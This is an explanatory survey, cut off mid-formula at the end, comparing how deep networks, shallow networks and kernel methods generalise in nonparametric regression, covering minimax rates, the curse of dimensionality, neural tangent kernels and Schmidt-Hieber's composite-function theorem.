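# Generalisation of deep networks compared with shallow and kernel learning: theory and evidence

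## Regression, estimators and rates of convergence

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to past cases predicts new ones. For example, a rule fitted to past house sales might predict a house's price from its floor area, age and distance from the centre of town. Classical methods average the prices of similar houses or fit a smooth surface through them. Neural networks pass the input through layers of simple units whose settings depend on the data, and deep networks, which have several such layers, now dominate work on images, speech and text. For about a decade, theorists have asked whether a deep network predicts new cases better than a classical learner given the same examples, and whether anyone can prove it.

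A proof needs a model of where the examples come from and an exact description of each competitor.

### The regression model

Each example is a pair (X, Y). The input X is a list of d numbers, and d is the input dimension; the output Y is a single number. The model is

Y = f(X) + noise,

where the noise averages zero whatever the input. The function f is the regression function: f(x) is the average output for the input x, and it is what the learner tries to recover. The learner sees a sample of n independent pairs and nothing else. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, the paper behind much of the modern theory, scales every input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the noise to be standard normal. Other authors vary these details, but the model is nearly always this one.

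An estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a predicted function, written f̂. The natural test of f̂ is its expected squared error on a fresh pair, E[(Y − f̂(X))²]. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, expand the square. The error Y − f̂(X) is the sum of f(X) − f̂(X) and the noise, and because the noise is independent of everything else and averages zero, the cross term vanishes. What remains is

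E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²] + σ²,

with σ² the variance of the noise. Nobody can reduce σ², not even someone who knows f exactly. If prices scatter around their average with a standard deviation of $20,000, then no model has a root-mean-square error below $20,000. The part that an estimator can influence is the excess risk,

excess risk = E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²],

where the average runs over the new input and also over the sample, since another sample would have produced another f̂. "Learning faster" means that the excess risk shrinks faster as n grows.

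### The competitors

Most classical methods are linear estimators. A linear estimator predicts with a weighted sum of the observed outputs,

f̂(x) = Y₁φ₁(x) + … + Yₙφₙ(x),

and the weights φᵢ(x) may depend on all the inputs in the sample but on none of the outputs. The name does not mean that f̂ is a straight line in x; it can be as curved as you like. It means that if you add two sets of outputs for the same inputs, the predictions add too. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the outputs of nearby examples and gives closer ones more weight, is linear in this sense, and Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, add splines, Fourier estimators and Gaussian processes to the list.

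The linear estimator that matters most here is kernel ridge regression. Its user chooses in advance a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are, for instance exp(−‖x − x′‖). The kernel determines a space of functions and a norm on that space, which for the usual kernels is large for functions that wiggle a lot. Kernel ridge regression picks the function g in the space that minimises

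(Y₁ − g(X₁))² + … + (Yₙ − g(Xₙ))² + λ‖g‖²,

so λ sets the price of wiggling. The space can have infinitely many dimensions, which sounds hopeless for computation. But the minimiser is always a combination of the n functions k(x, Xᵢ), as Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, explains, and solving for the n coefficients gives

f̂(x) = (k(x, X₁), …, k(x, Xₙ)) (K + λI)⁻¹ (Y₁, …, Yₙ)ᵀ.

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) and I is the identity matrix. The outputs appear only at the far right, and everything to their left depends only on the inputs.

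Wavelet estimators can be linear or nonlinear. A wavelet basis is a fixed collection of localised waves ψ, and the estimator computes how much of each wave the data contain by averaging Yᵢψ(Xᵢ) over the sample. The estimator is linear if it keeps a set of waves chosen beforehand, but keeping only the waves with large estimated coefficients makes it nonlinear, because that choice depends on the outputs.

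A shallow network has one hidden layer:

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + v₁) + … + c_mσ(w_m·x + v_m).

Each of the m terms is a unit, or neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a shift, and passes the result through a fixed activation function σ, now usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(u) = max(u, 0). The network has m(d + 2) adjustable parameters. Many papers call it a two-layer or depth-2 network because they count the output layer.

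A deep network has two or more hidden layers. With L of them, its formula is

f(x) = W_L σ W_{L−1} σ … W₁ σ W₀ x,

read from right to left: multiply the input by a matrix W₀ of weights, apply σ with a shift to every coordinate, multiply the result by W₁, and so on. Setting L = 1 gives back the shallow network. With ReLU units the output is always piecewise linear in x, whatever the depth.

A shallow network differs from a kernel method when training changes its inner weights. Freezing the inner weights wⱼ and shifts vⱼ at arbitrary values and fitting only the outer weights cⱼ, by least squares with a penalty on their squares, gives exactly kernel ridge regression. The kernel is the sum over units of the product of each unit's outputs at x and x′. The estimator stops being linear in the training outputs only when those outputs also affect the inner weights, so that the units depend on the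 function being learned. In this process, called feature learning, training changes the internal representation of the input instead of reweighting fixed features.

Depending on how it is trained, a network with many layers can still be, for statistical purposes, a kernel method. Suh and Cheng explain that in a sufficiently wide network with a certain scaling of the weights, gradient descent (the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all weights in the direction that most reduces the error) leaves every weight close to its random starting value. The network then behaves like its first-order expansion around those starting values, and training amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

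One more definition concerns how a learner chooses among the functions open to it. The empirical risk minimiser over a class 𝓕 of functions is the member with the smallest average squared error on the sample,

f̂ = the g in 𝓕 that minimises (1/n) [(Y₁ − g(X₁))² + … + (Yₙ − g(Xₙ))²].

The corresponding (penalised) problem for kernel ridge regression has the closed-form solution above. The problem for networks has no closed-form solution, and gradient descent may stop at a solution worse than the minimiser. Schmidt-Hieber's analysis therefore includes a term Δₙ, the expected gap between the sample error that the training method reaches and the smallest sample error in the class. Δₙ is zero for the empirical risk minimiser. Much of the theory sets it to zero, an assumption that Suh and Cheng call strong.

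### Approximation error and estimation error

Nearly every proof in the field is organised around splitting the excess risk of a function from a class 𝓕, such as all networks of a given size, into two parts. The approximation error is the excess risk of the best function in 𝓕, the one a learner would pick with unlimited data. The estimation error is the additional excess risk that arises because the learner has only n noisy examples and picks a different function. If house prices rise and then fall with age, a model that is a straight line in age has an approximation error that no amount of data removes. A model with ten thousand free parameters may have almost no approximation error, but fifty sales are too few to determine its parameters.

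Turning this into a bound requires a measure of the size of 𝓕. The usual measure is the covering number N(δ), the smallest number of functions such that every member of 𝓕 lies within δ of at least one of them. For the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01, fifty constants suffice, each covering an interval of width 0.02. If a class has s such free numbers, the count is roughly 50 to the power s, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9s. The logarithm of the covering number is thus roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and it grows only slowly as δ shrinks.

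For deep ReLU networks the result is similar. Schmidt-Hieber considers networks with all weights between −1 and 1 of which at most s are non-zero, and shows that

log N(δ) ≤ (s + 1) log(2(L + 1)V²/δ),

where V multiplies together the widths of all layers, each plus one. Because V is a product over layers, log V increases with depth. Extra layers make the class larger even if the number of non-zero weights stays the same, though only mildly.

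The standard bound is then, leaving out constants,

excess risk ≲ (squared approximation error) + (log N)/n.

The estimation term arises because a worse candidate function can look better than the best one on the sample by chance. If its excess risk exceeds the best one's by r, the probability of this falls off roughly like exp(−nr). With N candidates, the probability that any candidate at least r worse than the best looks better is at most about N·exp(−nr), which is small once r is somewhat larger than (log N)/n. The learner is therefore unlikely to choose a candidate whose excess risk exceeds the best one's by more than this.

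The version with constants, which Schmidt-Hieber gives for functions with values between 0 and some B ≥ 1, reads (with a free parameter in it set to 1)

excess risk ≤ 4 [A + B²(18 log N(δ) + 72)/n + 32δB + Δₙ],

where A is the squared approximation error. Hayakawa and Suzuki found technical flaws in an early version of the proof and supplied a complete one of their own for a bound of the same form. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, later repaired some missing factors in the published argument, and its conclusion stands.

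The constants are large. With d = 10, five hidden layers of 50 units, 1,000 non-zero weights, B = 1 and δ = 1/n, the estimation term alone falls below 1 only at about 4.6 million examples. The functions all lie between 0 and 1, so the excess risk is at most 1 anyway, and the bound is uninformative for smaller samples. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to keep the constants small, and a sharper proof might well improve them. Still, theorists use bounds of this type to compare powers of n, not to predict the error of a particular network on a particular data set.

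*Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off as standard, and controls the covering number with the pseudo-dimension, a relative of the parameter count. Bach instead measures a network's size by its weights. He scales each unit of a shallow ReLU network so that its inner weights have length at most one, then limits the sum of the absolute outer weights, |c₁| + … + |c_m|, to D. For inputs of bounded length and a loss of bounded slope, the estimation error is then at most a constant times D/√n, however many units the network has. The bound can therefore be smaller for a network with a million tiny outer weights than for one with a hundred big ones.

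### The minimax rate

An estimator that always predicts 7 does superbly if f happens to equal 7. To rule out such flukes, theorists fix a class of possible regression functions and score each estimator by its excess risk on the hardest function in the class. The minimax risk is the best score that any estimator can get:

minimax risk = (smallest over all estimators f̂) (largest over all f in the class) E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²].

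As n grows this number shrinks, and the power of n at which it does so is the minimax rate.

The classical class consists of β-smooth functions. For β = 1 these are the functions that cannot change faster than in proportion to the distance between inputs: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for a fixed C. For β = 2 the first derivatives exist and obey the same restriction, for β = 3 the second derivatives do, and fractional values interpolate. A larger β means a tamer function. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, settled the rate for functions of this kind, and for the excess risk it is

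n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

(Stone's own exponent is half as large, because he measures the error before squaring it.)

The formula follows from the error bound above. Suh and Cheng cite Dmitry Yarotsky's theorem that a deep ReLU network needs about ε^(−d/β) non-zero weights to come within ε of every β-smooth function. With s weights, the squared approximation error is therefore about s^(−2β/d). The estimation term is about s/n, apart from logarithms. Adding weights lowers the first and raises the second, and the sum is smallest when they are about equal, at s = n^(d/(2β+d)). Both are then n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This argument shows only that one estimator achieves this rate. A separate theorem shows that no estimator can improve on it, because n noisy examples are not enough to distinguish certain functions that differ by many small bumps.

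An estimator is rate-optimal on a class if its excess risk shrinks at the minimax rate, regardless of the constant factor. In *Nonparametric Estimation*, Tsybakov uses the term this way for the local polynomial estimator, which fits a low-degree polynomial around each point and is rate-optimal for smooth functions of one variable when the error is measured at a single point. An estimator is almost rate-optimal if it misses the minimax rate only by a power of log n, a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Most results on deep networks are of this kind. For example, *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) shows that the empirical risk minimiser over a class of networks achieves the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) times (log n)^(2β/(2β+d)) on β-smooth functions. In *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*,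 Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) reach the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor with a deep network trained by gradient descent after its connections are randomly pruned.

Two rate-optimal estimators can differ a hundredfold in error at every sample size, because the rate omits constant factors. The minimax rate also describes only the hardest function in the class, and an estimator may do much better on an easier one.

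### The curse of dimensionality

When the excess risk falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), halving it requires 2^(1 + d/(2β)) times as many examples, a factor that grows exponentially with the input dimension d for fixed β.

| Input dimension d | Rate for β = 1 | Data to halve the excess risk, β = 1 | Data to halve the excess risk, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 2.4 times as much |
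| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much | 11 times as much |
| 100 | n^(−1/51) | 2^51 times as much, or about 2.3 quadrillion | 2^26 times as much, or about 67 million |

With a million examples, β = 1 and all constants set to 1, the rate gives an excess risk of 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.1 in ten and 0.76 in a hundred.

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the problem that volume grows exponentially with dimension. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) illustrates this with a grid. Covering the unit interval at a spacing of 0.01 takes a hundred points, and covering the five-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes 10^10 points. A learner that knows only that f is smooth has to infer f(x) from examples near x, and in high dimension there are hardly any.

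Smoothness can compensate for high dimension, but only if there is a great deal of it. The rate is n^(−1/2), at which four times the data halves the excess risk, when β equals d/2, so d = 100 requires fifty orders of smoothness. Suh and Cheng give the example of the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, where colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels give d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528, and β would have to be 75,264. Nobody has reason to assume functions that smooth, yet deep networks did very well on the task, and Suh and Cheng conclude that the rate for smooth functions cannot explain the success.

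No estimator can beat the minimax rate for smooth functions, so a learner can converge faster only if the regression function or the distribution of the inputs has some structure beyond smoothness that the learner can exploit. Researchers disagree about how much depth helps with this, and there are three main views. The first is that shallow learning is already optimal, because kernel methods and other classical estimators reach the minimax rate for functions that are merely smooth, so depth can improve only constants and logarithmic factors. The second is that deep networks learn composite functions faster. When f is a chain of simple functions of few variables each, their rate depends on the number of variables each function takes rather than on d. The third is that learned features matter more than depth, and that the important distinction is between learners that adapt their representation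 to the data, as a shallow network can, and learners that fix it in advance.

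## The case that shallow learning is already optimal

The view that shallow learning is already optimal rests on two kinds of result about β-smooth functions: a lower bound on the excess risk that holds for every estimator, and upper bounds for methods that do not use depth.

### A floor under every estimator

A numerical example illustrates the lower bound. Suppose two inputs are spread evenly over the unit square (d = 2), the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the functions have slopes of at most 1 (β = 1), and n = 10,000. The square can be divided into 100 cells of width 0.1. In each cell, f is a pyramid, 0.05 high at the centre and zero at the edges, that points either up or down. There are 2^100 ways to choose the directions, and each gives a function in the class.

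About 100 examples fall in each cell. The mean of 100 outputs is uncertain by about 0.1, which is twice the height of the pyramid's peak. The examples in the other 99 cells do not help, because the pyramids' directions are independent. Even the best possible guess at whether a pyramid points up or down is right only about 58% of the time. An estimator therefore does best to predict something close to zero everywhere, and its excess risk is then about the mean square of the pyramids, 0.0004. This is an average over the 2^100 functions, so the excess risk on the hardest of them is at least as large.

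With 160,000 examples, the same construction uses 400 cells of width 0.05 and pyramids half as high. Each cell holds 400 examples, so the uncertainty halves along with the height, and the chance of guessing a direction correctly stays at 58%. The excess risk falls to about 0.0001. This is a fourfold reduction from sixteen times the data, which matches the rate n^(−1/2) that the formula gives for β = 1 and d = 2.

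A β-smooth function can have a bump of height about h^β in each cell of width h. Each cell holds about nh^d examples, and the mean of their labels has an error of about σ/√(nh^d). A learner cannot reliably detect the bumps if h^β is no larger than this error, so for fixed σ the undetectable bumps can be about n^(−1/(2β+d)) wide. Missing them gives an excess risk of about h^(2β), which is n^(−2β/(2β+d)) at that width.

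Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found this exponent to be optimal. Stone's 1982 paper shows that the exponent is the same when error is measured by the average of any fixed power of the error. For the largest error anywhere in a bounded region, only n changes, to n/log n. Estimates of the derivatives of f converge more slowly. For the m-th derivative, β − m replaces β in the numerator of the exponent, and the denominator is unchanged.

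The calculation depends only on the probability of the data under each candidate function, not on how the estimator works. The limit therefore applies to every estimator, including histograms, deep networks and methods not yet invented, whatever the architecture, training method or computing budget.

### Classical methods that reach the floor

For β ≤ 1, a histogram achieves the optimal rate. In each of the 100 cells, it predicts the average of the outputs observed there. Each average has a variance of about 1/100, and a function with slope at most 1 varies within a cell by at most 0.0017 in mean square, so the excess risk is at most about 0.012. With 160,000 examples and 400 cells, it is at most about 0.003. At both sample sizes, the histogram is within a factor of about 30 of the lower bound. A deep network might reduce that factor, but it cannot improve the rate at which the risk falls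 with n.

The histogram and the Nadaraya–Watson average of nearby outputs are both linear estimators. *Optimal global rates of convergence* shows that the Nadaraya–Watson average reaches the optimal rate even when the inputs are unbounded, provided that extreme inputs are rare enough. This result answers a question that Stone left open in 1982.

Kernel ridge regression can exploit more smoothness than a histogram can. Its theory starts from the fact that a kernel and a distribution of inputs together determine a sequence of basic functions e₁, e₂, …, which for most common kernels run roughly from slow waves to fast ones. Each has an eigenvalue t_k. If f is the sum of the basic functions with coefficients a₁, a₂, …, the squared norm that the method penalises is

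a₁²/t₁ + a₂²/t₂ + …,

so a small eigenvalue makes a wave expensive to use. Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, impose two conditions. The capacity condition is that t_k shrinks like k^(−b) for some b > 1. The source condition is that

a₁²/t₁^c + a₂²/t₂^c + … ≤ R

for some c between 1 and 2. At c = 1 this only requires f to have a bounded norm, and a larger c requires the fast waves in f to be weaker still.

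The rate follows from balancing two errors. Kernel ridge regression with penalty λ (and with the squared errors averaged instead of summed) multiplies the coefficient of wave k by about t_k/(t_k + λ). This shrinkage adds at most Rλ^c to the excess risk. Waves with eigenvalues far above λ are left almost free, and those far below it are almost switched off. The number of effectively free coefficients is therefore the sum of the factors t_k/(t_k + λ), which Caponnetto and De Vito call the effective dimension, and it grows like λ^(−1/b) as λ shrinks. Each free coefficient adds noise of order 1/n. The excess risk is thus about

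λ^c + λ^(−1/b)/n,

and the two terms are equal at λ = n^(−b/(bc+1)), where both are n^(−bc/(bc+1)). At c = 1 the upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

Caponnetto and De Vito also prove that no other algorithm has a better rate under these conditions. Their proof generalises the pyramid argument. For a small ε, they find a set of functions about ε apart in excess risk, whose number grows exponentially in ε^(−1/(bc)). The sample provides information of order nε for telling these functions apart, and identifying the right one requires about ε^(−1/(bc)). Every rule will therefore often pick the wrong function until nε exceeds ε^(−1/(bc)). The two quantities are equal at ε = n^(−bc/(bc+1)), which gives the rate.

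The theorem gives the smoothness rate when the kernel's space consists of the functions with s square-integrable derivatives, where s > d/2. The kernel's eigenvalues then shrink like k^(−2s/d), so b = 2s/d. A function with β such derivatives satisfies the source condition with c = β/s, so bc = 2β/d and the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Since c lies between 1 and 2, β has to lie between s and 2s. The theorem therefore covers only functions with more than d/2 orders of smoothness, which means more than five when there are ten inputs. The right λ also depends on b and c, which users don't know, so they have to choose λ by trial on held-out data.

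The hardest function in a minimax bound can change with n, as in the example above, where the pyramids shrink as the sample grows. In practice, a user has one function and collects more data on it. Caponnetto and De Vito cover this case with what they call an individual lower rate. For every algorithm and every B > b, there is one fixed distribution on which the excess risk does not fall faster than n^(−cB/(cB+1)). Since B can be arbitrarily close to b, fixing the function barely improves the worst-case rate.

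Shallow networks also reach the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor. Lin (2018), in *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets*, cites a theorem of Maiorov showing that, for smooth functions, the empirical risk minimiser over shallow networks with certain activation functions has excess risk at most of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log² n. Chui, Lin and Zhou (2018), in *Construction of neural networks for realization of localized deep learning*, call this the best existing rate for shallow networks.

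### What a second hidden layer adds

Lin's own theorem is a good test of the view, because the deep network in it can do something that a shallow threshold network cannot, and the rate still does not improve. The network has two hidden layers, and the proof has four steps. (Lin writes r for β and m for the number of examples.)

The construction begins with a network that detects whether x lies in a given small cube. The first hidden layer uses threshold units, which output 1 if their input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A cube in d dimensions has 2d faces, and one unit for each face outputs 1 if x is on the inner side of that face. All 2d units output 1 if x is in the cube, and at least one outputs 0 otherwise. Their sum minus (2d − ½) is therefore ½ inside the cube and at most −½ outside. The second hidden layer is a single unit that multiplies this number by a large constant and applies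 a smooth S-shaped activation, so its output is almost 1 inside the cube and almost 0 outside. For a square in the plane, the network has five hidden units.

When d ≥ 2, no shallow network with finitely many threshold units can exactly represent the indicator function of the cube. In the plane, each unit jumps along an entire line, and a sum of units jumps by the same amount all along that line, except where it crosses other lines. The function that is 1 on a square and 0 elsewhere jumps along each side but not along the rest of the line containing that side. A shallow threshold network can therefore only approximate it, and needs more units for greater accuracy.

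Next, Lin divides the input space into q^d cubes, q per side, and gives each its own detector, weighted by the value of f at the cube's centre. The result is a step function. If β ≤ 1, f changes by at most about q^(−β) across a cube, so the squared approximation error is about q^(−2β). The theorem covers only β ≤ 1 because smoothness beyond that does not improve the error rate of a step function.

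The third step bounds the size of the class. The extra layer does not make the class much larger, because each second-layer unit takes input only from its own 2d first-layer units. The network has (4d + 2)q^d parameters. Lin shows that if the weights do not grow too fast, the logarithm of the covering number at distance δ is of order q^d log(q/δ), the same order as for a shallow network with a comparable number of units. If the S-shaped activation is the logistic function, the large constant in the second layer needs to grow only logarithmically, so the weights stay small enough.

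The last step sets q^(−2β) equal to q^d/n, which gives q = n^(1/(2β+d)). With high probability, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is then at most of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log n. (The printed theorem gives q the exponent d/(2β+d), which is the exponent for the total number of cubes. The proof uses the number per side.) With 10,000 examples, two inputs and β = 1, there are ten cubes per side, which gives the same 100 cells as the histogram.

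The two-hidden-layer network matches the classical methods. Lin's upper bound has one factor of log n and Maiorov's has two, but a smaller upper bound for one method does not prove that the other does worse. For functions assumed only to be smooth, Lin likewise concludes that deep networks do no worse than shallow ones and nearly reach the best rate possible for any scheme.

### Depth inside the neural tangent kernel

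Lin's estimator is an exact minimiser, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it. Networks trained by gradient descent may behave differently, so depth could still help them. For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel allows an exact comparison of depths, which again shows no advantage for either deep or shallow networks.

Write θ for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their random starting values. The first-order expansion that a very wide network follows during training is

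f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, and the vector ∇f(x; θ₀) plays the part of a fixed list of features of x. The tangent kernel is the product of the feature vectors of two inputs,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

As the layers widen, the randomness in θ₀ averages out and k approaches a fixed function that depends on the number of layers and the activation.

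For ReLU networks and inputs of length one, the limit depends only on u = x · x′, the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, build it from two functions,

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π and κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

Start with S₀ = T₀ = u, and for each hidden layer compute

S_ℓ = κ₁(S_(ℓ−1)) and T_ℓ = T_(ℓ−1) κ₀(S_(ℓ−1)) + S_ℓ.

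The tangent kernel T_L of a network with L hidden layers changes with depth. The ratio of its value for two inputs at right angles to its value for identical inputs is 0.16 with one hidden layer and 0.23 with two.

The rate, however, depends on how fast the eigenvalues shrink. On the sphere the basic functions are the spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine waves, each with a frequency k. Bietti and Bach prove that for high frequencies the eigenvalues depend only on how smooth the kernel is where two inputs coincide (u = 1) and where they are opposite (u = −1). Suppose near these points, at distance t, the kernel equals a polynomial in t plus a multiple of t^ν, where ν is not a whole number. Then the eigenvalues shrink like k^(−d−2ν+1). A sharper kink means a smaller ν and slower decay, much as a function with a corner needs more high-frequency waves than a smooth one.

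For one hidden layer, the kink comes from κ₀, since κ₀(1 − t) = 1 − (√2/π)√t + …. Hence ν = ½, and the eigenvalues shrink like k^(−d). Adding layers makes the kink larger but leaves ν at ½. Near u = 1, S_ℓ(1 − t) is 1 − t plus smaller terms, so applying κ₀ to it produces the same √t term with the same coefficient. Following the recursion, the coefficient of √t for L hidden layers is L(L + 1)/2 times its value for one layer, which makes it 3 times as large for two layers and 6 times as large for three.

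Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, state the result for inputs on a circle, where the spherical harmonics are ordinary sines and cosines. The eigenvalue at frequency k lies between two constant multiples of D²/k², where D is the depth of the kernel. Multiplying a kernel by D² has the same effect in kernel ridge regression as dividing the penalty λ by D². Up to constants, then, replacing a shallow tangent kernel with a deep one does little more than reduce the penalty, which the user could already adjust.

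Since their eigenvalues decay at the same rate, the deep and shallow kernels define the same space of functions, roughly those on the sphere with d/2 square-integrable derivatives. According to Bietti and Bach, the much simpler kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖) also defines this space. The exception is the shallow kernel without bias terms, whose eigenvalues vanish at high odd frequencies, so it cannot learn some functions that the deep kernel can. Adding a bias to each unit removes this difference.

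Combined with the theory of Caponnetto and De Vito, this gives a rate that does not depend on depth. There are about k^(d−1) spherical harmonics up to frequency k, so an eigenvalue k^(−d) corresponds to b = d/(d − 1). For a function in the kernel's space (c = 1) with ten inputs (d = 10), the excess risk falls like n^(−10/19), apart from a logarithm.

The theorem supports the view that shallow learning is already optimal by showing that depth does not automatically help once a network is wide enough. Bietti and Bach conclude instead that the kernel regime is too limited to explain the benefits of depth, and call for models of deep networks beyond kernels. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose weights barely move, and is consistent with both interpretations.

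### Deep networks trained by gradient descent

The tangent kernel describes an infinitely wide network, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that deep networks of finite width also reach the minimax rates known for kernels. Their result covers training by gradient descent and by stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. In the notation used above for kernel ridge regression, the excess risk is n^(−bc/(bc+1)) up to logarithms. Earlier theorems had shown this for shallow networks. The conditions are also weaker than Caponnetto and De Vito's, because c can be any positive number with c + 1/b > 1, so f may lie outside the kernel's space.

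The proof runs two learners side by side. One is the actual network, and the other is gradient descent with the infinite-width tangent kernel. The excess risk is at most a constant times the sum of two terms, the squared distance between the two learners and the error of the kernel learner. Existing theory bounds the second term. Zhou and colleagues bound the first by

C^L d (ηT)⁴ log²(m)/m,

where m is the width of each layer, η the step size, T the number of steps and C a constant that depends on the activation function. A wider network stays close to its kernel for longer. The kernel learner should stop when ηT is about n^(1/(c+1/b)), and for the distance to be as small as the target rate, m must be at least of order

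C^L d n^((c+4)/(c+1/b)),

again up to logarithms.

The required width is polynomial in n, but large. With one input and one derivative (c = 1, b = 2), the rate is n^(−2/3) and the width must grow like n^(10/3). For 1,000 examples, that is 10^10 units in every layer, before the factor C^L, and about 10^20 weights between two hidden layers. Gradient descent needs about 100 steps. Greater depth only worsens these bounds, because the required width and the bound on the excess risk both grow exponentially with L. Zhou and colleagues list reducing this dependence as future work, and they note that the linear approximation may fail when training is long or the network is not wide enough.

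The theorem also applies less broadly to functions of finite smoothness than its rate suggests. It requires activation functions that are bounded and twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, and it defines the class of functions by the tangent kernel's eigenvalues. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, is infinitely differentiable, so by Bietti and Bach's theorem its kernel has eigenvalues that shrink faster than any power of k when the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere. Every function that satisfies the source condition is then infinitely differentiable, so the class does not contain all β-smooth functions for any finite β. The result is strong evidence that a wide deep network can match its kernel, but it does not give a β-smoothness rate for every activation function it allows.

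For classification, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar tie for ReLU networks, with a much milder dependence on depth. It assumes that the tangent kernel's features separate the two classes with a margin γ. The bound on the expected loss is then of order L⁶/(nγ²) up to logarithms, where L is the depth and n is the sample size. The best kernel-type classifier achieves 1/(nγ²), so the two rates have the same power of n, but the deep network's bound is worse by a factor that increases with depth. The network's width has to grow only as a power of log n, but also as L^16/γ^8.

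### Functions that are more than smooth

Those who hold this view accept that these results cover only classes of functions defined by smoothness alone, or by a kernel's own measure of smoothness. The lower bound needs all 2^100 patterns of pyramids to be possible. If house prices in neighbouring cells must rise and fall in related ways, most of the patterns are ruled out, and the lower bound may be smaller, depending on what assumption replaces smoothness. Lin also says that showing the power of depth in terms of optimal rates requires more restrictions on the regression function. His second theorem restricts it to functions that are zero on most of the input space, and the bound for these is smaller.

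Ganguli and Constantinescu find in experiments that the tangent kernel does as well as trained networks or better on smooth targets. In their theory, the kernel has an exponential disadvantage only for functions such as a rapidly oscillating sawtooth, which a deep network can build from few parts.

Structure beyond smoothness does not always favour depth. Chui, Lin and Zhou assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of low dimension d* inside the d-dimensional space, as they might if ten measurements all depended on two underlying quantities. They construct a network with three hidden layers whose excess risk falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d*)). With β = 1, d = 10 and d* = 2, this is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/6). They present this as an advantage over shallow networks, for which the best existing bound still depends on d. But their network identifies the cell of the surface that contains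 x and returns the average of the observed outputs in that cell, rather than learning by minimising an error. The weights in this average depend only on the inputs, so the network is itself a linear estimator.

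## The case that deep networks learn composite functions faster

β-smooth functions are hard to learn as a class because they can vary independently in every part of the input space. Many real quantities have more structure. A surveyor might rate a house's condition from its age and the date of its last renovation, rate its location from the distances to the centre and the nearest school, and then work out a price from the two ratings. The price depends on four inputs, but no step uses more than two numbers. Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep networks can exploit this kind of structure, so that their rate of convergence depends on the number of variables in each step rather than the total number of inputs.

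### Composite functions and their rate

A composite function is a chain

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

in which the output of each function is the input of the one to its left. Each level g_i turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list comes from a component function that uses at most t_i numbers from the old list. The components at level i are β_i-smooth, with a fixed bound K on their size and their derivatives. For the house, level 0 has two components (condition and location), level 1 has one (price), and t_0 = t_1 = 2.

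Several classical statistical models are composite. An additive model, f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d), has d components of one variable each at level 0 and a sum at level 1. The sum takes d variables, but addition is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow the rate. A generalised additive model applies another unknown function h to this sum. Most functions can be written as a chain in many ways. The theorem holds for each of them, so the fastest of the resulting rates applies.

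An error at one level passes through all the later ones, which may enlarge it. Suppose that a later level takes a square root, which is ½-smooth. An error of 0.0001 in its input can then become an error of 0.01 in its output. A later level that is at least 1-smooth is harmless by comparison, because it multiplies the error by at most a constant. The effective smoothness of level i takes this into account:

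β_i* = β_i × min(β_{i+1}, 1) × … × min(β_q, 1).

For example, the square root of a square root is a fourth root, which is ¼-smooth, and the formula gives β_0* = ½ × ½ = ¼. The rate for the whole composite class is

φ_n = the largest, over all levels i, of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

This is the rate for smooth functions with t_i in place of d and β_i* in place of β, taken at the level where the rate is slowest. The input dimension d appears in the exponent only if some component uses all d inputs.

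### The theorem and its correction

The estimator is a ReLU network with L hidden layers. All its weights and shifts lie between −1 and 1, at most s of them are non-zero, and its output stays below a fixed bound that is at least K. Schmidt-Hieber's first theorem requires s to be of order nφ_n log n. Every hidden layer must have at least about nφ_n units, with no upper limit, so the network may have far more possible connections than there are examples. The depth must be at least a certain multiple of log n and at most of order nφ_n.

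Under these conditions the excess risk is at most

C φ_n L log² n,

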